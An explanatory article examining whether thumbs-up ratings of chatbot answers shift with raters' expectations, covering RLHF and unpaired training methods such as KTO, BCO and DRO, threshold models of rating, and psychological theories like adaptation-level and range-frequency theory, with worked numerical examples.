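# Do thumbs-up ratings of AI answers depend on what raters expect?

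## Thumbs, scores and comparisons as feedback

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Continuing text is not the same as answering a question well, so developers then train the model further to make it more likely to give answers that people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its classic form, people judge a sample of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judgments.

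Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up is comparing it with some idea of how good an answer should be. That standard may be fixed, or it may depend on the answers the person has received recently. If it depends on recent answers, a thumbs-up for a weak chatbot and a thumbs-up for a strong one don't measure the same thing, so a developer can't pool them as if they were equivalent.

### Three forms of feedback

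An answer here means one model output for one prompt. People judge answers in three main ways, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples of each. In a paired comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. With a numerical score, the person grades one answer, typically from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). A thumbs rating is cruder, since the person can only mark an answer up or down. Thumbs and scores are both single-answer ratings, because the person sees only one answer.

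Developers commonly train models on comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games by showing people two clips of one to two seconds each and asking which they preferred. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over a typical pair. Two long chatbot answers take longer to read, and every prompt needs both a chosen and a rejected answer, which is why Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the work as labour-intensive. It is also expensive, since Lambert's example of a small contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000, and the buyer can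 expect to throw out a fair part of the early batches.

Single-answer ratings, by contrast, accumulate through ordinary use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that such data are cheaper, quicker to collect and more abundant than comparisons. They designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), now a widely used training method, to need only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Methods that learn from separately rated answers are called unpaired. Some data can only be used with unpaired methods. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, point out that a person's past writing does not include a second, worse text for the same prompt. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) makes a similar case for image generators, where feedback more naturally comes as separate scores, such as one to five stars from a user.

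*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), shows how this works at scale. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold on an answer to attach a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million training examples from ordinary traffic, raising the share of hearts to a tenth of the set. They labelled every answer without a heart as a negative example.

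The main advantage of thumbs is that people use them more than stars. When Netflix tried thumbs in place of its five-star film ratings, ratings activity rose by 200 percent, according to its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. But each thumb carries less information. In *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026) estimate from a collection of film ratings that a five-point answer contains about 1.7 times the information of a like or dislike. On that estimate, the five-point scale is worth using if it drives away less than about 40 percent of those who would otherwise respond. Netflix's stars drew roughly a third as many ratings as its thumbs, a loss of about two thirds.

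### The rater's standard

The simplest model of a thumbs-up has three quantities. Let u be the quality of the answer to the person rating it, e a random disturbance (haste, mood, a misread sentence), and c the rater's standard, the level above which this person gives a thumbs-up. Then:

thumbs-up if u + e > c

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) uses a version of the model without the noise, in which users range from lenient (low threshold) to stringent (high threshold). The model extends to numerical scores by adding cut-points. A scale from 1 to 5 has four, and the score depends on where u + e falls among them. Hu and colleagues treat likes and stars as the two-category and five-category cases of this model. When a rater's standard changes on a scale, the cut-points move, together or separately.

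People differ in where they set the cut-points between scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, reports that among annotators who scored items one at a time, personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10 percent for one annotator to 81 percent for another. *Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2013) handles the same difficulty in ratings of machine translations by estimating separate cut-points for each user. These are differences between people, however, and such models usually treat each person's standard as fixed, so they leave open whether one person's standard changes.

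If the standard does move, the thumbs alone will not reveal it. If the noise follows the standard normal curve, the probability of a thumbs-up is Φ(u − c), where Φ(x) is the share of that curve lying below x. This probability depends only on the difference u − c, so raising the standard by one unit has the same effect on the thumbs as making the answer one unit worse. A developer who sees approval fall therefore cannot tell from the thumbs whether the answers got worse or the users got harder to please.

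A paired comparison escapes this. Take two answers with qualities u₁ and u₂ and let one person judge both at one time, so that a single standard c applies to both. The person prefers the first answer if it clears the standard by the larger margin:

u₁ + e₁ − c > u₂ + e₂ − c

u₁ + e₁ > u₂ + e₂

A choice between two answers doesn't depend on how strict the rater is, so a lenient and a stringent rater who agree about quality will, noise aside, make the same choice. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of comparisons, has the same property because it makes the probability of preferring one answer a function of the difference between the two answers' rewards, and adding a constant to both doesn't change the difference. Ranking n items from comparisons takes on the order of n log n questions. But Villemaud and colleagues find that with thumbs from users whose thresholds are unknown,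 a near-perfect ranking takes on the order of n² users, even though their model has no noise and everyone in it agrees on the true order.

But when c drops out of a comparison, so does any information about whether either answer was good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

The cancellation also requires that the comparison really took place. Developers often build pairs afterwards from separate ratings; one simple recipe, which Lambert describes, takes the highest-scored answer to a prompt and matches it with a lower-scored one at random. Suppose the first answer got a thumbs-up under standard c₁ and the second a thumbs-down under standard c₂. All that follows is:

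u₁ + e₁ > c₁ and u₂ + e₂ ≤ c₂

u₁ + e₁ − (u₂ + e₂) > c₁ − c₂

If the two standards are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the pair is as good as a real comparison. If the first rater was more lenient by two units, the first answer can be almost two units worse and still enter the training data as the winner. The same thing can happen with a single rater whose standard rose between Monday and Friday.

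In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) studied how to pick the better of two items from reviewers' scores. In their basic case, a different reviewer scores each item on a private scale, and nothing is known about the scales except that better items get higher scores. They proved that no deterministic rule, including picking the item with the higher score, is guaranteed to beat a coin toss under every possible pair of scales. They also found that a randomized rule does beat the coin toss, whatever the scales, if it picks the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores.

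Seeing a second answer may change more than a rater's standards. In one test in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two answers side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the order implied by scores collected one answer at a time. The two orders disagreed in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities of an answer when they see another beside it. That would be a change in u, so subtracting c would not remove it.

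### Three senses of "expect"

To say that a rater's standard depends on expectations is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for reading the evidence.

What a rater expects can depend on the answers they have just seen. Someone who has read ten excellent answers in the past half hour has them in mind when rating the eleventh. Those ten form the context set, the items against which a rater judges the present one. Lambert raises a version of this worry about paid annotators, whose labels reward modelling treats as independent even though a person's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row.

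An expectation can also come from long experience. A person who has used the same assistant every day for two years has a sense of what such programs can do, and a few unusual answers in one afternoon may hardly change it. Finally, an expectation may come from what someone else says rather than from experience, as when a company announces that its new model is far better than the old one, or when annotators read instructions on what deserves a 5.

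What raters have just seen, what they have heard and their long-term experience can create conflicting expectations, as when a long-time user of a poor chatbot reads that today's update is a great advance. An experimenter can change what people have just seen within a single session, and what they have heard with a sentence. Long-term experience is harder to study. Nobody can assign two years of it at random, so the evidence has to come largely from people who acquired it on their own, and who may differ in other ways too.

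Expectations could push ratings in either direction. After a run of good answers, raters might judge a middling one more harshly than they otherwise would (contrast) or more favorably (assimilation).

### Logs and the models behind them

Developers get most thumbs ratings from a log, a stored record of prompts, answers and the ratings users gave them. The model that produced those answers is often not the one the developer now wants to train. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) calls the model that produced them the "logging policy". In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt.

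Training data are on-policy if the answers came from the model being trained and off-policy if they came from a different one. Strictly, on-policy answers must come from the model as of its latest update. Lambert notes that people who train on preferences use the term more loosely, for answers from the same version of the model or a closely related one. By either definition, last year's log is off-policy for a new model built from scratch this year.

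The reference model is a saved copy of a model, usually the one from which training started, and it stays fixed while the new model changes. A model trained only for high reward could drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so developers penalise the new model for moving its probabilities too far from those of the copy. KTO and related methods also use the copy to measure how much more probable an answer is under the new model than under the reference model. Despite its name, the reference model has no connection with the standard against which a rater judges an answer.

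The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data concerns which model produced the answers. But the raters in a log were also users of the older model, and their expectations came largely from using it.

Suppose two people rate the same middling answer, one after months of using a weak model and the other after months of using a strong one. The answer has a quality of 5 on an arbitrary scale, and experience has set the first person's standard at 4 and the second's at 6. If their judgments of quality include standard normal noise, the first person gives the answer a thumbs-up 84 percent of the time and the second 16 percent of the time. The second person also rates a slightly better answer, with a quality of 5.5, and gives it a thumbs-up 31 percent of the time. A developer might later pair the first person's rating of the worse answer with the second person's rating of the better one.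 When only one of the two answers has a thumbs-up, it is the worse answer about 92 percent of the time. If either person had compared the answers side by side, they would have preferred the worse one about 36 percent of the time.

The figures are invented and assume contrast. Under assimilation, the user of the strong model would be the more generous rater, and the error would be in the opposite direction. If standards don't shift, the two people have the same standard on average, and the log needs no correction.

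## What KTO and similar methods assume about the person rating

To train on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, a developer needs a rule for how much each rating should raise or lower the probability of the answer. KTO takes its rule from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, so the same $60 can please someone who expected nothing and disappoint someone who expected $100. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, 2.25 times as much for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

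KTO's reference point is a property of the model in training, and raters have no influence on it. Having a reference point therefore doesn't mean that KTO allows for raters' expectations.

### The loss, term by term

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The KTO loss starts from the implied reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A reward of 1 nat means the answer is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, and 10 nats means about 22,000 times. The log-ratio is called a "reward" because, in a model that had perfectly achieved the usual RLHF training objective, it would match the true reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

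The reference point in the loss, z0, is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would give to the prompt. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the model in training and the reference model agree, and it grows as they differ more.

The difference r − z0 then goes through the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

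thumbs-up: v = λ_D σ(β(r − z0)), loss = λ_D − v

thumbs-down: v = λ_U σ(β(z0 − r)), loss = λ_U − v

The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens and is usually 0.1. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, respectively. Kahneman and Tversky's value curve uses a power function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced because it made training numerically unstable.

Suppose both weights are 1, an answer has a reward of 10 nats, and z0 is 4. The logistic function of 0.1 × (10 − 4) is about 0.65, so the loss is 0.35 if the answer has a thumbs-up and 0.65 if it has a thumbs-down. Training reduces the loss by making the answer more probable if it has a thumbs-up and less probable if it has a thumbs-down.

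Since the curve is flat at both ends, an answer whose reward is far from z0 has little effect on the model. At β = 0.1, an answer 30 nats away has about 18 percent as much effect as one at z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because a thumbs-up on an answer that the model has come to find very improbable may be a labelling error. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but necessary. However, the flattening offers little protection against unusually lenient or strict raters. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every reward and z0 are zero, and every thumbs-up has the same weight, as does every thumbs-down.

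KTO's weights for desirable answers (λ_D) and undesirable answers (λ_U) correspond to loss aversion in prospect theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should have more influence than a thumbs-up, since people feel losses more strongly than gains. But the default weights are equal, and in the original experiments, weighting gains more heavily generally worked better. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving the undesirable answers more total weight.

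### Two different reference points

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of training directly on pairs of answers, uses the rejected answer as the reference point for the chosen one. KTO has no rejected answer, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer "in relation to all possible outputs", and they weight those outputs by their probability under the model in training.

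This assumption is hard to accept as a description of a rater, because someone who gave a thumbs-up last March had seen answers from the chatbot of that time, and the model now in training did not exist yet.

Computing z0 exactly would also take too long, because the model would have to write many new answers at every step. KTO instead estimates z0 from a small batch of examples already in the training data. It shifts the answers along by one place, so that each prompt is paired with the answer to a different prompt. A tax question may be paired with a sonnet, for example. KTO then computes r for each mismatched pair, averages the results and replaces a negative average with zero. The correctly matched answers would give a poor estimate, since they are often in the data because they are clearly good or clearly bad.

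The researchers concede that this estimate is biased, but they add that a human reference point would be biased too. People don't perceive everything a model might write, and they would give too much weight to outputs they had recently rated, whether or not those outputs suited the current prompt. Tversky and Kahneman called this habit of judging by what comes easily to mind the availability heuristic.

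The KTO paper raises the possibility that a rater's standard depends on recent answers, but the batch estimate does not model this. The software normally shuffles the data, so the mismatched answers are not the ones the rater had just seen. Their average also measures how probable they are under the model rather than how good they were. The paper leaves the question open, saying that a value function for gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". A later method, Humanline, addresses the related question of which outputs people perceive as likely.

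The loss reference point z0 and the rater's standard c are therefore separate quantities. z0 is measured in nats, changes throughout training and is the same for every example in a batch, while c is a level of quality in one person's mind, whose effect was fixed once that person pressed the button. If a developer has already trained the model to imitate the same desirable answers, z0 quickly falls towards zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it can then be set to zero. This would be true whether the raters had been generous or harsh.

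### What sets the direction of an update

The gradient of the KTO loss shows how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of an answer change the model. The rule below is deduced from that gradient; the KTO paper does not state it.

Suppose many people rate the same answer to the same prompt, and a share p of them give it a thumbs-up. Each thumbs-up pushes the log-probability of the answer up with force λ_D k, and each thumbs-down pushes it down with force λ_U k, where

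k = β σ(β(r − z0)) [1 − σ(β(r − z0))]

The average push is then

k [p λ_D − (1 − p) λ_U]

The factor k is positive for every value of z0, so the loss reference point can change the strength of the push but not its direction.

With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer up when p is greater than one half. In the threshold model of a thumbs-up, p = Φ(u − c), so p exceeds one half exactly when u exceeds c. KTO with equal weights therefore promotes an answer that meets its raters' standard and demotes one that falls short. In the earlier example, the same answer got 84 percent approval from a user of a weak model and 16 percent from a user of a strong one, so the first user's ratings would push it up exactly as hard as the second user's would push it down.

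Weights that balance the two classes move the dividing line to q, the share of thumbs-up in the whole dataset. The classes balance when λ_D q = λ_U (1 − q), and training then pushes an answer up only if p is greater than q. In a log where 80 percent of the thumbs are up, training pushes down an answer with 70 percent approval. If the developer tilts the weights toward thumbs-up by the full factor of 1.5, the dividing line falls to about 73 percent, and the answer still goes down.

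Balancing gives some protection if all raters become stricter together, because p and q both fall. It gives much less if only some raters become stricter, because approval of the answers they rated falls by the full amount while the dataset average barely changes.

Users rarely rate exactly the same text twice. When an answer has only one rating, p is the probability that it would have got a thumbs-up, and the rule describes the expected push. The rule covers only the push from an answer's own ratings. Training on one answer also affects others, because they all depend on the same model parameters. The value of z0 affects how much each answer counts.

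Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper concerns a dataset in which most people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. With equal weights on desirable and undesirable answers, KTO moves the model towards A. DPO can leave B more probable than A if B was much more probable in the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a 60–40 split, B would have to start out about 58 times as probable as A. Following the majority makes sense if the two groups have different tastes. But when people rate answers one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the disagreement may be between lenient ratings from one month and strict ratings from another. The majority then depends on which month supplied more ratings.

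### What the KTO experiments tested

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by removing or changing them one at a time. They trained versions of one model on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, and evaluated them on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

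| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation of good answers | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Removing z0 lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Keeping only one answer per prompt, which halved the data, lowered them slightly less. KTO without z0 still did much better than DPO on these two tests, and removing z0 made almost no difference on a general knowledge test and a programming test. The term clearly helps with training, but this is not evidence that it resembles a human reference point. The judgments in UltraFeedback came from a language model, so no person's expectations were involved.

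Most of the other experiments used human preferences, but the researchers made the single labels by splitting pairs. They treated the winner of each comparison as desirable and the loser as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. A desirable label in such data means that the answer beat the other answer in its pair, so the rater's standard had cancelled out before the labels were used in KTO. The split also produces equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, so q is one half and the two dividing lines in the previous section coincide.

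The researchers tested whether KTO was still benefiting from data that came in pairs. In one test they discarded 90 percent of the desirable answers, which left most undesirable ones without a partner, and raised λ_D, the weight on desirable answers, to 13.33 to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still outperformed its DPO counterpart. In another test they removed 72 percent of the data by keeping only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. A language model acting as judge rated the KTO model's answers above the dataset's own in 63.1 percent of cases, compared with 60.0 percent for DPO trained on all the pairs, though the margins of error overlap.

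These runs show that KTO can learn from one answer in a pair when the other is left out of the training data. But the label on the remaining answer still came from comparing it with the one the researchers removed. To test how KTO performs when raters' standards shift, they would have needed people to rate answers one at a time after different recent experiences.

### What comparisons leave out

Single ratings might contain information that comparisons lack, for a reason given in Theorem 4.2 of the KTO paper. Adding a positive constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy under the usual RLHF objective. But if the reference point stays the same, every answer to that prompt counts as a larger gain or a smaller loss. Two sets of rewards can therefore predict the same choices but different levels of satisfaction.

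Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with a language model as judge. The human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9 percent of cases, and the DPO model's in 62.1 percent.

The theorem depends on a fixed reference point. If all answers to a prompt improved by two units and people's reference point also rose by two units, people would be as satisfied as before. Unlike comparisons, single ratings reflect an overall change in quality, but they mix it with any change in the rater's standard.

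### Other baselines

Several later methods replace z0 with a different baseline. In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), Jung and colleagues train the model as a classifier, so that its implied rewards separate thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down answers. They prove that the classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Their baseline, δ, is the midpoint between the average implied rewards of the two groups of answers. They chose it because it brings the two losses closer together.

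This baseline has more influence than z0. For one answer with an approval share of p, with every thumb weighted equally and the factor β now included in r, the BCO loss pushes r up when p is greater than σ(r − δ) and down when it is smaller. If that were the only answer in training, r would stop changing once p equaled σ(r − δ), whereas KTO would keep pushing in the same direction, ever more weakly. BCO in effect fits the odds of a thumbs-up. An approval share of 84 percent would place the answer about 1.7 above the baseline, and a share of 16 percent about 1.7 below it. If the difference in approval came from the raters' standards, the model would learn that as well.

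BCO also corrects for uneven data. A chatbot that writes well and codes badly will collect thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts, so Jung and colleagues give more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up set. In one test against answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the plain classifier won 12.2 percent of comparisons and the full method won 16.2 percent. The correction assumes that the two sets differ only in their prompts, so it cannot detect whether people rated the same kind of answer to the same kind of prompt more strictly in one month than in another.

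Researchers often choose the baseline for computing convenience. Ma and colleagues found that BCO's baseline drifts towards whichever class is more common in the batch, so they keep a separate running average for each class. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to models that refine a whole text in parallel, for which z0 requires too much computation. They used the batch's average implied reward instead, because it reduces random variation in the updates. Automatic judges preferred the resulting model to the original in 65.9 percent of cases on one dataset and 62.3 percent on another. Neither change added an assumption about how people rate.

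A baseline can also vary with the prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, object that KTO assumes a single constant for every prompt in a batch. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), works with numerical scores and trains a second network to estimate a value V(x) for each prompt. This value is roughly the score that the reference model's answers to the prompt tend to get, with extra weight on the best ones. Training then tries to satisfy

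score − V(x) = τ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where τ controls how far the model may move from the reference model. An answer becomes more probable than before only if it scores better than V(x).

A language model acting as judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4 percent of cases with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model. DRO had an advantage in this comparison because it used the full scores, while KTO had only thumbs ratings that the researchers made from them. A comparison of two versions of DRO is more informative about baselines. The smaller model beat its starting point 76.6 percent of the time with separate values and 72.1 percent with one value for the whole batch.

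A per-prompt baseline can correct for some differences in raters' standards. If people mark all answers to coding questions one point lower than other answers, V(x) falls by one point for those prompts and the trained model is the same as before. With thumbs ratings, this correction is only approximate, because a shift in standards doesn't change every approval rate by the same amount. But V(x) depends only on the prompt, so if the same people marked one point lower in June than in January, the network would learn a value between the two, and the January answers would look better than they were.

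*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) builds the baseline into the reward. It replaces an answer's reward with its rank among the answers that the reference model might give to the same prompt. Rank among alternatives also matters in range-frequency theory, a psychological account of how people rate. In this method, however, the alternatives come from the reference model, and a scoring program has to rate them too. A log with one thumb per prompt does not include those ratings.

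### Turning scores into thumbs

Researchers often lack real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they derive them from scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold, labelling answers above it desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to extreme scores. Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which left far fewer thumbs-up than thumbs-down on some kinds of task. Richemond and colleagues set the threshold for their KTO baseline at the average score of each batch.

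With a fixed threshold, a label depends on two standards, the rater's for what deserves a 5 and the researcher's for whether a 4 is good enough. The choice of threshold matters most when scores bunch together, as they do when language models act as judges. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve such judges score answers one at a time. On a scale from 1 to 5, one large Llama model gave the better and the worse answer the same score in about 42 percent of pairs. When judges scored the same answer repeatedly, even the most consistent ones gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 percent of the time. With scores this close together, moving the threshold by one point can change a large share of the labels, and an answer near the threshold may get its label by chance.

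Setting the threshold at the batch average also makes an answer's label depend on the other answers in the batch. An answer with a score of 7 gets a thumbs-up in a batch of weak answers and a thumbs-down in a batch of strong ones. The labels therefore show a contrast effect even if the person who gave the 7 had a stable standard.

### Where the labels come from in 2025 and 2026

Unpaired methods are now common, though they are often used without thumbs ratings from people. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares KTO with other standard methods, and *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to query suggestion in on-device assistants. For *Bathys* (2026), a family of search agents, developers compared KTO with DPO on data from the same pool and chose KTO because it produced a stronger, more stable model. Their examples came from the agents'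 own search attempts and from contrasts with a stronger model.

In other projects, the developers decide in advance which answers are good. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) labels doctors' original replies undesirable and more soothing rewrites of them desirable. Ma and colleagues treat a user's own writing as a thumbs-up and other people's writing as a thumbs-down. Nobody rated these texts one by one, so no rater's standard could shift. Shifting standards become a problem when a developer feeds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly into KTO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises.

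Computer code allows a stricter check because a program can test it. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split programs into functions and labelled each by whether it passed automatic tests. Adding these labels to ordinary KTO improved a small model's result on a hard programming benchmark by 11.5 percent. The researchers then used a language model instead of tests to label the functions. It often marked working functions as failures, and the models trained on its labels produced worse code.

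## Models of how people rate one thing at a time

KTO and related methods use ratings that people have already given, so they don't need to explain how the rater's standard c formed. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1940s, mostly by asking people to judge simple things such as lifted weights, tones and squares. In all their theories, whether a person calls something "heavy" or "good" depends on what else that person has encountered. The theories differ on what people retain from those encounters, which might be an average, a ranking or just the last few items, so they lead to different predictions about when c will move and how far.

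### An average of past items

In adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson proposed in 1947, people judge each new item by how far it falls above or below the adaptation level, a weighted average of all their relevant experience. If the theory applies to thumbs ratings, c is the adaptation level, and a rater gives a thumbs-up when an answer is better than the average answer in their mind.

Suppose a person reads ten answers, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10. One possible stream is mostly weak and the other mostly strong:

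weak: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10

strong: 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10

Both streams contain an answer of quality 6. It gets a thumbs-up in the weak stream, where it is above the average of 4.4, and a thumbs-down in the strong stream, where it is below the average of 6.6.

The average also includes people's earlier experience, which Helson called the residual context. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, cite a study that asked people of different ages at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies 49. Similarly, a rater might have used a chatbot whose answers averaged 3 for a long time before seeing the strong stream. If old and new experience count equally, the adaptation level is 4.8, and the answer of quality 6 still gets a thumbs-up. The theory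 doesn't specify these weights, so researchers have to estimate them from data.

A single average can only shift all judgments up or down by the same amount. Birnbaum and Rouvere point out that adaptation-level theory implies two parallel curves if people rate the same items in two contexts. On a five-point scale, all four cut-points would move together.

### Range and rank

Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets out the main alternative, range-frequency theory, which dates from the 1960s. On this theory a judgment is a compromise between an item's position in the range of the context set and its rank within the set:

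J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (item − worst) / (best − worst)

F = (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

The rank counts up from the worst item, n is the number of items, and w is the weight on the range. J, R and F all run from 0 to 1. Birnbaum and Rouvere report that studies typically find about equal weights for range and rank.

For the answer of quality 6, R is 5/9, or 0.56, in both streams, because quality runs from 1 to 10 in both. But the answer ranks eighth from the bottom in the weak stream, where F is 0.78, and fourth from the bottom in the strong one, where F is 0.33. With w = 0.5, J is 0.67 in the weak stream and 0.44 in the strong one. A rater who gives a thumbs-up whenever J exceeds 0.5 will therefore approve the answer in the weak stream and reject it in the strong one. The difference is entirely a frequency effect, since only F changes between the streams.

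A change in the range can have the same result. Suppose a developer improves the worst answers in the weak stream, so that every answer below 5 becomes a 5. The range is now 5 to 10, and R falls to 1/5, or 0.2. The answer of quality 6 still ranks eighth, so F remains 0.78, but J drops from 0.67 to 0.49 and the answer narrowly misses a thumbs-up. The same change to the strong stream would lower J from 0.44 to 0.27.

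A rater's standard is the quality at which J reaches 0.5. This is about 4.5 in the weak stream, halfway between the answers of quality 4 and 5, and about 6.5 in the strong stream. Both figures are close to the adaptation levels of 4.4 and 6.6, so comparing these two streams could not show which theory was right.

Range-frequency theory also has a consequence for anyone who tracks approval over time. Percentile ranks always average one half, however good the answers are, so an improvement can raise the average judgment only through R. Parducci derives

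average J = 0.5 + w(M − m) / (best − worst)

where M is the average quality and m is the midpoint between the best and worst items. For the weak stream the formula gives 0.44, and for the strong one 0.56. Average quality differs by 24 percent of the range, but the average judgment differs by only 12 percent. The thumbs understate the improvement too. With the cut at 0.5, the rater approves four of the ten weak answers and six of the ten strong ones. A rater who kept the standard of 4.5 throughout would have approved eight of the strong ones. If every answer improved by the same amount, M and m would rise together and approval would not change at all.

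Better answers can reduce satisfaction. Parducci describes a series of cash prizes from 1 to 21 cents, most of them near the top, for which the formula predicts an average rating of 4.5 out of 7. Replacing half of the 21-cent prizes with 30-cent ones lowers the prediction to 4.0, because the other prizes now sit lower in the range. For a chatbot, this would mean that a few brilliant answers could lower the approval of its other answers.

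All these calculations assume that the context set contains only the current stream. Old memories would dampen the changes, at least for a while.

### Ratings with only two categories

Range-frequency theory was developed around scales with five to nine points. An extension of it covers ratings with two categories, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. It assumes that people compare the item with a typical example, or prototype, of each category, and that they do so on the internal scale J rather than on the scale of physical size or quality. Context can therefore change how well people tell two items apart, as well as how high they rate them.

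In the experiment behind the extension, participants sorted squares by size into two categories, while the experimenter varied the range of sizes and how often each size appeared. Squares shared across conditions became easier to tell apart when the range was narrower, or when more of the squares fell in their part of the range. The model accounted for both results.

A simplified calculation shows why J has this effect. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the judgment, and the rater gives a thumbs-up when the noisy judgment exceeds 0.5. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* uses the same kind of noise in a range-frequency model of students' dissatisfaction. In the original weak stream, an answer of quality 6 gets a thumbs-up 80 percent of the time, and an answer of quality 8 gets one 95 percent of the time. Once every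 answer below 5 has been raised to 5, the figures are 48 and 89 percent. The rater has become stricter, but the thumbs also separate the two answers better because their J values are further apart and the noise is the same.

Crowding works similarly. Answers of quality 3 and 5 get 17 and 61 percent approval in the weak stream, where several answers are close to them in quality, and 5 and 20 percent in the strong stream. From the weak stream to the strong one, the distance between these two answers shrinks from 1.25 to 0.83 standard deviations of the noise, while the distance between answers of quality 8 and 10 grows from 0.83 to 1.53. Users of a weak chatbot should therefore be better than users of a strong one at telling bad answers from fair ones, but worse at telling good answers from excellent ones.

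The simple threshold model cannot produce this pattern, because changing c does not change the distance between two answers. A developer could remove a shift in c by estimating each user's strictness and subtracting it, but this would not remove the stretching and squeezing of J.

### Rank without range

Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, keeps the rank and drops the range. Its premise is that people can easily tell which of two things is better but don't place them on a scale of amounts. To judge an item, they recall a sample of similar items and count how many are worse. The item's value is its relative rank in the sample, the same F as before.

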